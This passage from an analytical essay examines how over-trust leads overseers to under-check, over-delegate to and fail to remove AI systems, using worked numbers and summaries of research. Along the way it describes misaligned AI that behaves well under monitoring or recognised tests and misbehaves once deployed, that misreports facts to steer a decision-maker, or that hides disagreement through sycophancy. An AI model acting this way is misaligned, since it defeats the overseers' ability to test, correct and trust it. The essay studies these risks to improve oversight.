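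In the model's standard setting, mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point a round, each check deducts 0.25 points from the checker, and a pair plays 50 rounds on average. A player who checked a reliable partner every round would lose 12.5 points, while one who checked the first three rounds and a quarter of the rest would lose about 3.7. The trusting strategy also misses most occasional slips because they happen in unchecked rounds, and this avoids cycles of retaliation. That tolerance can be useful between equals, but the missed slips may be the evidence an overseer needs.

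A partner can exploit this strategy by behaving well until checks become rare and then cheating. Perret and colleagues included players who do this, but the trusting strategy remained common because occasional checks limited the damage. Checks could safely become rarer where the temptation to cheat was lower. When they cut checks from a quarter of rounds to one in 25, cooperation fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the temptation is high, but rose in the two games with milder conflicts of interest. The researchers compare the exploiting players to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals during training and pursues other goals once monitoring is relaxed. An update that made a system worse could do similar harm without any deceit.

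This makes it hard to call reduced checking a mistake in itself. If checking takes effort and a system has done well, an overseer with accurate beliefs would also check less. The model is a limited guide to AI oversight because the researchers fixed the checking rate in advance, and all the players belong to one population and copy each other. But checking does take effort, and careful checking may become harder to sustain as systems improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that errors become rarer as accuracy improves, and that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. It also cites Bastani and Cachon, who show that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

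### When checking confirms the error

In the 20-case calculation, whoever checks a case finds out the truth, but on hard questions the checker may be wrong too. Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two experiments on this problem. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The participants had been told that an AI was right most of the time, but not always.

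In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. The model's own direct answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting them all.

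Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. They were also less confident in the model, which was usually right, so their probability estimates were less accurate.

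Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model simply gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. They warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model whose wrong beliefs were consistent, or one that was good at deception.

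The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read an answer and the reasons for it from GPT-4, a stronger model that was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools. Half also received AI-written guidelines suggesting what to look up.

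The guidelines did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. In the first wave of 67 people, those with guidelines did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave of 39 people, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, there was no difference. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested lines of research likely to be useful, so better guidelines might have done more.

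After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, where a wrong answer cost them money. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. A wrong answer can contain several true statements, and someone who looks those up will find that they are true.

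Confirmation bias may not have been the whole cause, because the questions were difficult and some of what people found online may have supported the wrong answer even on an unbiased reading. Participants moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong, so their research helped somewhat. A separate group of ten people who never saw the AI's answers scored 73%, about the same as the main participants. Two of the ten beat all 106 main participants, and two others did worse than nearly everyone. With so few people and such varied scores, the comparison can't show whether seeing the AI's answer first lowered people's scores.

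In the running example, imperfect checks can be enough to keep an unsound system in use. Suppose the overseer examines all 20 cases but catches only one of the two errors. She counts 19 successes and one failure, which puts her odds that the system is sound at 19 × 1.1¹⁹ × 0.1, or about 11.6 to 1. With a belief of 0.92, she keeps the system and can truthfully report that she checked every case.

### Slow updating with full feedback

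The participants in those two experiments did not find out the right answers as they went along. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment that gave participants this feedback. 240 people did ten rounds of each of three tasks with a simulated AI assistant, which was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

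At the start of each task, the researchers asked people what they would believe after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. They used the replies to work out how firmly each person held their first estimate, and therefore how far that person should have moved. Someone who starts at 70%, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, should drop to about 64% after one error. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, so this person would drop to about 67%. Inconsistent replies to the opening questions could make people seem slower to adjust than they were, though several ways of handling such replies gave similar results.

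Slow updating delays correction but does not prevent it. If the overseer in the running example saw all 20 results but each one moved her log odds only half as far, she would end at about 0.82 instead of 0.51 and would still remove the system. Slow updating does more harm when she sees few results, or when the system changes so often that she may be using a new version by the time she has learned about the old one.

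The participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those who finished a task with a belief 10 points higher began the next one 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error, because the AI's accuracy on one task had no bearing on its accuracy on the others. Outside the experiment it may be partly reasonable, since doing well at one task can be evidence that a system is generally capable. It is still risky with a chatbot that does many things under one name. Users can easily judge its prose, and their good opinion of it may carry over to its legal advice, which they can't judge.

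People who believed the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer, and people who were more confident in themselves were less likely to. For each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation, people's initial estimate of the AI's accuracy was about 8 points higher. People who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic.

### When errors do correct beliefs

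There is good evidence, however, that people notice when a machine makes mistakes and react strongly. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a review of research on shared decisions between people and machines, reports that each mistake an overseer perceives makes them more likely to reject the machine's later advice. Biswas and colleagues cite research in which a few visible errors reduced trust by more than Bayes' rule would justify, which is hard to reconcile with the slow updating in their own experiment. Their participants may have expected regular errors and seen them steadily, so that no single error shocked them.

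A strong reaction to an error can also be right. In the running example, a single error lowers the overseer's confidence in the system from 0.95 to about 0.66. With these error rates, she would be correct to drop the system after one mistake, though an observer might accuse her of algorithm aversion.

Experience corrects mistaken beliefs about an AI system best when errors become obvious quickly and the person who sees them also decides whether to keep using it. A programmer whose coding assistant produces code that won't run finds out within minutes and can stop using it. But a tumour that an AI system misses may stay hidden for years. If a system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the employer may never find out, because nobody sees how well the applicant would have done. And a nurse may see a tool fail every week while the manager who decides whether to renew its licence sees only a summary.

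A serious error gets attention and may lead to an investigation, but its severity alone doesn't make it better evidence that the system is unsound. Serious errors are also often rare. Suppose sound systems cause a disaster in 1 case in 10,000 and unsound ones in 1 case in 1,000. An unsound system then has a 61% chance of getting through 500 cases without a disaster, and an overseer who sees this will rightly raise her belief that the system is sound from 0.95 to about 0.97. If a disaster follows, her belief drops to about 0.75 and she removes the system, so experience corrects her only after a disaster has happened.

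Frequent small errors might protect an overseer better than rare large ones. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites research showing that people who have seen an automated aid make mistakes check its advice more, and notes that people who have always found an assistant right can sensibly copy its verdicts. The paper is mainly about how well people learn to judge for themselves, and it proposes a test of its theory but does not report one. But if the pattern holds for oversight, obvious mistakes on easy cases will prompt overseers to make checks that could also reveal mistakes on hard ones. They will check a system less if it is right on every easy case, even if it is often wrong on hard ones and its hidden errors do more harm.

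## How a mistaken belief becomes greater authority

The argument so far has considered only whether an overseer keeps a system or removes it. In practice, she also decides how much it may do. A hospital can give a diagnostic tool one test result or the patient's whole record, and a software firm can let a coding agent only suggest changes or also merge them. The argument's third premise is that overseers give larger roles to systems they believe are sound.

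The experiment by Biswas and colleagues provides some direct evidence for this, since people who thought the AI more accurate let it answer more often. But the Greek teachers deferred more to an AI that they rated below a human colleague, so belief is not the only influence on how much authority people hand over. Neither experiment asked anyone to decide a system's long-term role. The best guide to that decision is a set of mathematical models of what a sensible person would do, given her beliefs.

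### How much discretion to give

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models a designer who decides which patients to treat without knowing whether her AI is aligned. An aligned AI tries to help her, a misaligned one tries to harm her, and both know exactly who needs treatment. The designer knows only that 40% of patients need it. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and leaving a patient alone is worth 0. Without the AI she treats nobody, since treating everybody would average 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per patient.

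She can give the AI one more fact about each patient, which splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. She doesn't know how this fact relates to the need for treatment, so she asks the AI what share of each group needs treatment. She then treats everyone in a group if the reported share is at least half.

In the best case, the 40% group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. The AI reports this, and she gains an average of 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the fact is just as informative, but the AI falsely reports that nobody in the 40% group needs treatment and two-thirds of the 60% group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report is consistent with everything she knows. She treats the whole 60% group, none of whom need it, and loses an average of 0.6 per patient.

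If *a* is the chance that the AI is aligned, and she weights the two extremes by that chance, then

value of full discretion = 0.4*a* − 0.6(1 − *a*) = *a* − 0.6.

Full discretion is therefore better than using no AI when *a* is above 0.6. A designer who believes *a* is 0.8 expects to gain 0.2, but if the true chance is 0.5, she loses 0.1 on average. A designer who makes the opposite mistake, believing *a* is 0.4 when it is 0.8, uses no AI and forgoes an expected gain of 0.2. Fudenberg and Liang do not calculate these losses, but both follow from the numbers in their paper.

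She also has a middle option: giving the AI a fact that singles out just under 20% of patients. An aligned AI can then find her nearly 20% who need treatment, and a misaligned one can get nearly 20% treated needlessly. A false report cannot get the remaining patients treated, because she would treat them only if at least half needed it. That would be more than 40% of all patients, and she knows that only 40% need treatment.

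| | AI aligned | AI misaligned | Expected, if she believes 0.8 | Actual, if the truth is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited discretion | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.12 | 0 |
| Full discretion | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.20 | −0.10 |

If limited discretion is available, full discretion is best only when *a* is above two-thirds. Limited discretion is best when *a* is between a half and two-thirds, and below a half she should not use the AI at all.

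The limit caps the designer's worst loss at 0.2 instead of 0.6. But if she believes 0.8, she thinks full discretion is better by 0.08, so she will not choose the limit. It then protects her only if someone else imposes it, or if she committed to it before she came to trust the system. Milder over-trust does less harm here. If she believes 0.62 when the truth is 0.5, she chooses limited discretion, which on average leaves her no worse off.

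Fudenberg and Liang show that when fewer than a third of patients need treatment, or more than two-thirds, the best choice skips the middle option and jumps from no discretion to full discretion as *a* passes a half. Near that threshold, a tiny error in belief can lead someone to give the AI full discretion when it should have none. Such an error loses little, because the two choices are worth almost the same there, but the loss grows as the gap between belief and truth widens.

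The worst case in this model is severe, but it requires an AI that knows the truth and wants to do harm, and a fact that separates the patients perfectly. An incompetent AI would probably do less damage, so the model is about over-trust in intentions more than in competence. The model also covers only a single decision. A real designer who treated 60% of her patients and helped none would soon find out if she followed them up, so the model fits best where outcomes arrive late or nobody records them.

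### Workers who stop doing the task

AI systems get much of their authority at work from employees who let the AI do a task and do not check the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice. In the model, a worker can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and spend effort looking for errors. She chooses what is best for herself, but her employer cares more than she does about whether the task succeeds.

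In the paper's standard illustration, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 if the task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume the worker cannot recognise the AI's errors, so checking is pointless for her. We also assume she believes the AI is right 70% of the time.

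| Effort the task costs her | Her result if she does it | Her result if she delegates | What she expects from delegating | Employer's result if she does it | Employer's result if she delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 4.9 |

When the task costs her 1, she would do it herself if her belief were accurate. Because she is mistaken, she delegates it, and she loses 0.4 and her employer loses 2.3. When the task costs her 3, she delegates it regardless of what she believes, and her employer loses 1.7. Correcting her belief would not prevent this second loss, which comes from the difference between her interests and her employer's.

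If this worker judges the AI accurately, she delegates any task that costs her more than 1.4. Overestimating the AI by five percentage points lowers that threshold to 0.7, and underestimating it by five points raises it to 2.1. Across workers with different skills, Huang and colleagues similarly find that overestimating the AI widens the range of workers whose delegation harms the employer, while underestimating it widens the range who do the work themselves.

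Over-trust also makes checking look less useful. If the AI is wrong 35% of the time but the worker thinks it is wrong 30% of the time, she expects to find about a seventh fewer errors than she actually would for the same effort, so she will tend to check less.

An improvement in the AI can also do harm in this model. If the AI really becomes right 70% of the time, the worker whose task costs her 1 correctly switches to delegating. Her employer's result drops from 7.2 to 6.2, because the AI is still worse at the task than she is. An observer who saw only the extra delegation and the poorer results might wrongly blame over-trust.

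These calculations use chosen numbers and are not findings about real workers. Huang and colleagues show how to estimate such numbers from data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. A case counted as a success only if all 14 possible findings matched the experts' labels. The clinician succeeded in about 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI's help, and the AI alone succeeded in 14. With the AI, the clinician spent about a third less time per case. The two-case difference could easily be chance, and even if it were real, a clinician who cared about time might sensibly accept it.

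### One task or any task

A good record should earn a system more authority only over problems like those in the record. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) makes this point by comparing universal delegation with context-specific delegation. In universal delegation, a person is willing to hand an agent any decision. In context-specific delegation, she hands over only certain decisions, or accepts that the agent will get some wrong as long as it does well on average.

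Universal delegation, in which a person lets an agent make any decision for her, provably requires near-perfect alignment. If she knew exactly what the agent believes and wants, she would have to agree with its preference between any two actions, because if they disagreed about even one pair, someone could construct a decision in which the agent would choose against her. Context-specific delegation requires much less alignment. People let advisers manage their savings, even though they would prefer not to pay the fees, because the advisers' skill is worth more to them than the fees.

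One of their examples has Alice deciding whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. The average is 2, so left to herself she always opens it. Bob knows more than she does, because he can rule out one of the values that is not in the box. If he shared her goals, letting him decide would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob's own payoff differs from hers, by +4 half the time and by −3 the other half, so he sometimes opens a box that she would leave shut and leaves one that she would open. With Bob deciding, Alice averages 1.92. (Herrmann and colleagues use a scoring rule in place of these plain averages and also conclude that she should not delegate.)

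If Alice is right about Bob's competence but wrongly thinks he shares her goals, she gives up a sure average of 2 in the hope of 2.33 and ends up with less than 2 on average. Her mistake does little harm here because the decision involves only one box, but the same mistake would affect every decision she let him make.

Over-trust is likely to do most damage when an overseer gives a system more authority. An overseer who has watched a coding agent suggest good changes for a year has evidence about its suggestions, but much less about what it will do with permission to change live software. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment carried their beliefs from one task to the next, and a manager who expands a system's role because of its record may be doing the same.

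Herrmann and colleagues add that a more powerful agent faces different problems, because it has options that people lack. This "reach" can make even a misaligned agent worth using if the agent brings better opportunities. It can also expose the person using the agent to outcomes that were impossible when she decided for herself, and the agent's record in a narrower role includes no evidence about those outcomes.

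In principle she could learn by trial and error. In preliminary simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a person who repeatedly chose between deciding for herself and delegating came close to the best policy. But their learning method relies on continuing to try both options, and a hospital that has stopped making a decision without its AI no longer collects evidence on how well it would do alone. Herrmann and colleagues also warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

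### Real authority without a decision to grant it

In Fudenberg and Liang's example, the designer makes every treatment decision herself, but the misaligned AI's report determines which patients she treats. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, summarises their view as saying that real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, and applies it to AI systems that advise managers. A system that proposes the options and describes the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority while the managers still sign every decision.

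Suppose a system picks three suppliers out of forty and a manager chooses one of the three. The manager makes the final choice, but the system has made 37 of the 39 rejections. She can judge the three and will probably learn how the chosen one performs, but she will not learn whether the system rejected a better one unless she looks at the other 37. The way each option is described can also affect her choice. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even though every disclosed fact is true.

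An AI system's authority to shortlist proposals can depend on over-trust, because a manager who knew that the shortlists were poor would ask for the full list. But even a manager with accurate beliefs may accept a mediocre shortlist because she has no time to read forty proposals. Sparing managers this work is a large part of why organisations buy such systems.

Some of the real authority may belong to the company that made the system. An organisation can change the instructions it gives a commercial model, but it cannot change how the vendor trained the model to follow values such as safety and honesty. Park tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 20 two-option decisions, changing the context to see whether their recommendations changed. Meta's Llama was much less able to change its recommendation after this training than before it, even when the context gave a legitimate reason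 to. The commercial models were about as rigid as the trained Llama, or more so.

The vendor and the public may want a system to be rigid about safety, but the danger for an overseer is not knowing that it is. She may think a recommendation responds to her organisation's circumstances when the system would have given the same one in almost any circumstances. Even if the advice is competent, she then overestimates how far it reflects her organisation's priorities.

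Nobody decides to grant an AI system real authority, so there is no obvious occasion to withdraw it. A hospital that formally approves a tool has a dated record of the approval. If its doctors gradually stop disagreeing with the tool, however, there may be no record of when it began to determine their diagnoses. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), repeated patterns of trust can influence who does what in an organisation and become embedded in its structure.

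### The stake of those who approved it

Whoever approved a system also looks bad if it fails. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students played an executive dividing money between a company's divisions. They gave more to a struggling division if they had picked it themselves than if someone else had. The experiment concerned business investments, so it supports a claim about AI systems only by analogy.

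In the running example, keeping a system is worth 10*p* − 9, where *p* is the chance that it is sound. Suppose the overseer has such a stake and would lose 2 in reputation by admitting a mistake. She then prefers to keep the system whenever 10*p* − 9 is above −2, or *p* is above 0.7. A successor with no stake would still use a threshold of 0.9. If both correctly believe that *p* is 0.8, the overseer would keep the system and her successor would remove it.

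The overseer in this example has no false belief, but other people may. If the hospital's board thinks the chance is 0.95 and would overrule her if it knew the truth, the board's over-trust is keeping the system in place, and she has a reason not to correct it. Her stake may also affect what she believes. Someone who wants a system to be sound can find excuses for each error, so her belief may stay at 0.95 when the evidence should have lowered it. A new overseer would help in both cases. Better evidence might change the mind of an overseer who is deceiving herself, but one who already knows the truth would learn nothing from it.

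### Lost skills and alternatives

Doing without an AI system requires someone or something else to do the work. *Verification Learning Theory* links trust in AI to the loss of that alternative. In its model, people keep the skill of judging claims mainly by checking claims themselves, and they check less when they think their AI assistant is more reliable. How much skill they lose therefore depends on how reliable they *think* the assistant is. Two people with identical assistants could end up with very different abilities because one was more sceptical.

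In the model, a warning has less and less effect on people who see no errors. A person's belief is a weighted average of what she was told and what she has seen. Suppose someone told her that the assistant is right 80% of the time, and she gives this as much weight as ten observed answers. After 20 correct answers in a row, her estimate is (8 + 20)/30, or about 93%. She will then check less than she did at first, unless the task requires her to check.

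The model's predictions come from simulations, but the earlier research cited alongside it suggests that AI assistance can reduce skill. High-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam without it than students who had practised unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. There are reports of similar losses in programming and colonoscopy, though the colonoscopy study was observational. These findings don't establish how much of the loss over-trust causes, since people may also lose practice when they judge a system quite accurately but let it do the work.

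Lost skill makes the system harder to remove and can also leave people less able to see that they should remove it. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker whose skill at spotting errors falls below a certain level stops checking altogether. If she believes the AI is right 70% of the time when it is actually right 65% of the time, that level rises by about a sixth, so a worker whose skill is declining stops checking sooner. She then no longer gets the practice that would maintain her skill or the evidence that would correct her belief.

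Alternatives outside the organisation can disappear in a similar way. A rival supplier that loses enough customers may close, and the old software may stop working with newer equipment. If many organisations over-trust a system at once, they could therefore make it harder to leave, even for an organisation that never shared their mistake.

### The trust trap

Influence can also feed back into trust. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates 1,000 people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, based on the past. Its influence moves her values towards that estimate, while learning from experience moves them towards the values that the model treats as the best fit for current conditions. Those conditions change.

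The important assumption concerns when people use the assistant. If *d* is the distance between the user's values and the assistant's estimate of them, then

chance of use = exp(−5*d*²).

Whether the user keeps using the assistant therefore depends only on whether they agree. If her beliefs and its answers gradually become wrong in the same way, she keeps using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

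In one simulation, conditions changed suddenly and sharply at step 30 of 150. People whose assistants influenced them weakly became badly mismatched with the new conditions, then recovered quickly. Those whose assistants influenced them strongly stayed mismatched and kept using the assistants heavily.

The paper's formulas show the same thing for a single user when conditions change steadily. With the standard settings, her belief lags behind actual conditions by 0.08 if the assistant's influence is 0.1, and by 0.24 if it is 0.5. In both cases her belief is 0.02 away from the assistant's estimate, so the chance that she uses it is 99.8%. An overseer who judged the assistant by how much people used it would see no difference between the two cases.

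Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape because it hides disagreement. At a distance of 0.5, the chance of use is 29%, but it rises to 78% if sycophancy hides 80% of the disagreement the user would otherwise notice (multiplying 5*d*² in the formula by 0.2).

The trap arises because the simulation assumes that agreement leads people to use the assistant more, so it is not evidence that people behave this way. Cheng and colleagues' experiments give the assumption some support, since people trusted a flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. But the simulation leaves out how capable the assistant is, which surely matters to real users. The simulation is also about values, and nobody in it grants or withdraws formal authority.

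An organisation could fall into a similar trap if the people overseeing an AI system judged it by a standard that the system had influenced. Suppose a hospital starts sorting its cases into the categories its diagnostic tool uses. Conditions that fit none of the categories would then be missing from both the tool's output and the hospital's statistics, so the tool's record would look better than it should. Tomašev and colleagues do not model this, and how often it happens is unknown.

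### False belief or the cost of switching

Economists have a well-developed account of entrenchment that does not involve false beliefs. In 1989 Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described how managers can make themselves expensive to replace by investing the company's money in projects that depend on their own particular skills. Suppose a rival manager would have been worth 10 to the company and the present one is worth 8. If the present manager has tailored the company to himself so that the rival would now be worth only 7, well-informed shareholders will keep him, even if they understand exactly what he has done.

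An AI system can become hard to replace without any such plan, because people build their work around it. Its vendor may well plan for this, since customers who store everything in one company's format find it harder to leave. Users can also make replacement harder by protesting when a company withdraws a model, as some did over GPT-4o. An overseer who knew the whole truth about the system would still face all of these obstacles.

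The counterfactual test shows what a false belief adds to these costs. In the running example, keeping the system is actually worth −1.0, but the overseer thinks it is worth +0.5. If the removal cost is 0.5, an overseer with accurate beliefs would remove the system, but she keeps it because of her false belief. Her over-trust changes the decision only when the removal cost is less than 1.0, the actual loss from keeping the system.

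At a removal cost of 3, both overseers keep the system, but they would probably behave differently. The accurate one knows that she is stuck with a bad system and has a reason to lower the removal cost, for instance by training staff to work without it or by testing a rival product. The one who over-trusts it sees no problem and may let the remaining specialists go, which would raise the removal cost further.

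A false belief can also create a switching cost that remains after the belief is corrected. Suppose the hospital loses 1.0 for every year that it keeps the system. The one-off cost of removal starts at zero and rises by 1 each year, as staff leave and records move into the system's format. When the hospital learns the truth, it compares the cost of removal with the loss from five more years of use. If it learns the truth after three years, removal costs 3 and keeping the system costs 5, so it removes the system. If it learns after six years, removal costs 6, so it keeps the system even though nobody over-trusts it any more. An approval that expired after three years would have made the hospital review the system while removal still cost less than keeping it, and the hospital would have removed it if the review had uncovered the truth.

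## Screening: testing systems when the tester's beliefs are wrong

An approval that expires forces an overseer to review a system, but the review helps only if she tests the system properly and believes the result. Economists study such tests as part of screening, in which one side of a bargain tries to learn something that the other side knows about itself. In 1976 Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz analysed an insurer that cannot tell careful customers from careless ones. The insurer can offer a cheap policy under which customers pay part of any loss, and a more expensive one with full cover. Careful customers expect few losses and choose the cheap policy, while careless ones choose full cover, so the insurer can tell them apart by their choices.

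An insurer can screen customers by offering a cheap policy that suits one type of customer better than the other. An overseer of AI systems usually has to use tests instead, and a test is useful only if sound systems pass it more often than unsound ones. An incompetent system will fail a hard enough test. A system with bad aims is more difficult to catch, because it may be able to pass any test it recognises and misbehave afterwards.

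### Tests that a system cannot recognise

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model an overseer who must decide whether to deploy an AI that may be misaligned. The task is the same in tests and in real use. The AI can do it the way the overseer wants or the way a misaligned AI would prefer, and she can neither punish it nor limit its options. If a misaligned AI knows which runs are tests, it behaves well in all of them and misbehaves once deployed, so she learns nothing from the tests.

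The overseer in the model can therefore erase the AI's memory between runs, or run many identical copies of it, and make every test look exactly like real use. The AI knows the rules but not whether the current run is a test or real use. A misaligned AI that always behaved well would gain nothing from being deployed, and one that always misbehaved would never be deployed, so it does best to misbehave some of the time. As a result, the overseer catches some misaligned AIs during testing (the screening effect), and those she misses behave well some of the time in real use (the disciplining effect).

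The payoffs determine which effect is more useful. Suppose, as in the running example, that good behaviour in real use is worth 1 to the overseer and bad behaviour is worth −9. Suppose also that 20% of AIs are misaligned. By its own standards, a misaligned AI that is deployed loses 1 if it behaves well in real use and gains *R* if it misbehaves. It gets 0 if she does not deploy it. When *R* is 9 or less, her best possible result is to deploy every aligned AI and no misaligned one, which is worth 0.8 on average. Chen and colleagues prove that she can get as close to this as she likes by adding tests. If *R* is 4 and a single failure disqualifies the AI, their formula implies that a misaligned AI has a 40% chance of passing if there is one test, a 4% chance of passing all ten if there are ten, and a 0.4% chance of passing all twenty if there are twenty.

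When *R* is above 9, a misaligned AI has so much to gain from deployment that it will behave well most of the time to get it. With *R* at 19, deployment is still worthwhile for it as long as it behaves well less than 95% of the time. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 to the overseer, so she would rather deploy it than not. With enough tests, her expected value approaches 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but only if she commits in advance to a deployment rule. Without a commitment, the AI can count on her deploying it as soon as it is worth anything to her, so it will behave no better than that requires. The most she can get is then 0.8, which takes 18 tests in this example.

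These results hold for any prior the overseer starts with, provided she can run enough tests. In this model an aligned AI never fails a test, so a single failure proves misalignment even to an overseer who was almost certain the AI was aligned.

Over-trust does more harm if the AI remembers earlier runs. The overseer can still create some uncertainty by choosing the number of tests at random, but eventually her plan will require her to deploy the AI when she knows that a misaligned one would misbehave. Chen and colleagues show that unless she can commit to the plan in advance, testing does not help her and she can only act on her prior, however mistaken it is.

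Some of the model's assumptions are less restrictive than they look. Screening still works if the AI can pick up clues about whether a run is real, as long as there are enough tests and every clue that could appear in real use also keeps appearing in tests. If no test ever included a bank confirming a payment, an AI that saw such a confirmation would know that the run was real. Misalignment may also be milder than in the model. If a misaligned AI would rather behave well in real use than stay out of use, the overseer can get good behaviour every time, whether or not she erases its memory.

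The assumption that the overseer can grade every test perfectly is harder to relax. Chen and colleagues think the assumption is plausible for tasks such as proving a theorem but questionable for long-term planning. Their model also leaves out what happens after a failure. They note that a misaligned AI might misbehave more freely if it expected the overseer to replace it with another AI with similar goals.

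### What a test seems to be worth

Tests are free in that model. Real tests take time and money, and sound systems sometimes fail them, so an overseer has to decide whether a test is worth running. Suppose sound systems pass a test 95% of the time and unsound ones pass it 40% of the time. The payoffs are the same as in the running example, and the overseer keeps the system if it passes and removes it if it fails.

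If she believes the system has a 0.95 chance of being sound, she expects to keep it and be right with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and to keep it and be wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Her expected value with the test is 0.9025 − 9 × 0.02, or about 0.72. Without the test she would keep the system and expect 0.5, so the test seems worth about 0.22 to her. The same calculation for other beliefs gives:

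| Her belief that the system is sound | Expected value without the test | Expected value with the test | What the test seems worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 (she removes it) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0 (she is indifferent) | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | under 0.005 |

The test seems most valuable to an overseer whose belief is right at the threshold. If it costs 0.05, anyone whose belief is above about 0.98 will skip it. Anyone above about 0.991 would skip even a free test, because she would keep the system even if it failed. A more accurate test would make little difference. To someone whose belief is 0.99, even a perfect test would be worth only 0.09, which is the loss of 9 it could prevent multiplied by the 1% chance she sees of needing it.

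If the true chance that a system is sound is 0.8, keeping it without a test is worth −1.0 and keeping it only if it passes is worth +0.04. Over a hundred such systems, an overseer who tests would keep 76 sound ones and 8 unsound ones, for a total of +4, while an overseer who keeps them all would lose 100. The second overseer saves 0.05 per system by skipping the test but forgoes 1.04. Her decision is reasonable given what she believes, so telling her to weigh her options more carefully would not help.

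An overseer with accurate beliefs would not run this test either. Her belief is 0.8, so she would remove the system even without testing it, and she values the test at only 0.04. Only the moderately over-trusting overseer, whose belief is 0.95, would run it. An outside observer of these three therefore could not tell from an overseer's decision not to test whether she trusted the system too much.

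### A wrong prior and a wrong view of the test

An overseer who does run the test can still misread the result. A sound system fails 5% of the time and an unsound one 60%, so a failure should divide her odds that the system is sound by 12. If she starts with a belief of 0.95, her odds fall from 19 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, which is a belief of 0.61, and she removes the system.

Now suppose she thinks that sound systems fail this test 30% of the time, perhaps because its questions seem unrealistic to her. A failure then only halves her odds that the system is sound, as the first mistake did in the running example, so her confidence falls to about 0.905 and she keeps the system.

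A wrong view of the test can therefore do more harm than a worse prior. An overseer who starts at 0.99 but understands the test drops to 0.89 after one failure and removes the system, while one who starts at 0.95 but makes excuses for the system keeps it. The second overseer would also see no reason to run the test, since neither result would change her decision.

More testing can correct either mistake, but at different speeds. An overseer who understands the test loses confidence in an unsound system, measured in log odds, about six times as fast on average as one who thinks sound systems fail 30% of the time. But even the second overseer would remove the system after another failure.

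An overseer who makes excuses only after seeing a failure is worse off. Suppose she counts each pass in full, which multiplies her odds that the system is sound by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, but discounts each failure. If a failure divides her odds by less than about 1.8, she will on average grow more confident in an unsound system the more she tests it, even though it fails 60% of the time.

Data on how often similar systems have turned out to be unsound could correct this overseer's prior, but would not change her view of the test. To correct that view, she would need to know how often systems already known to be sound fail the test.

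### Two systems competing for approval

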